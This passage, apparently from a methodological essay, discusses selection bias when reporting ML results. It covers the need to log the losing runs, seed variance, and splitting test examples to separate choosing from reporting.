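A reader can repeat the selection only if the log includes the losing runs. Li, Ge and colleagues print the score of every seed for their baselines and winning programs, which shows how reliable the winners are but omits the runs they were chosen over. A sweep with one seed per configuration doesn't let a reader choose on some seeds and report on others either. If its log contains each model's answer to every test example, a reader can still choose on half the examples and report on the other half, but this removes only the bias due to chance in the test set, not the bias due to chance in the seed.
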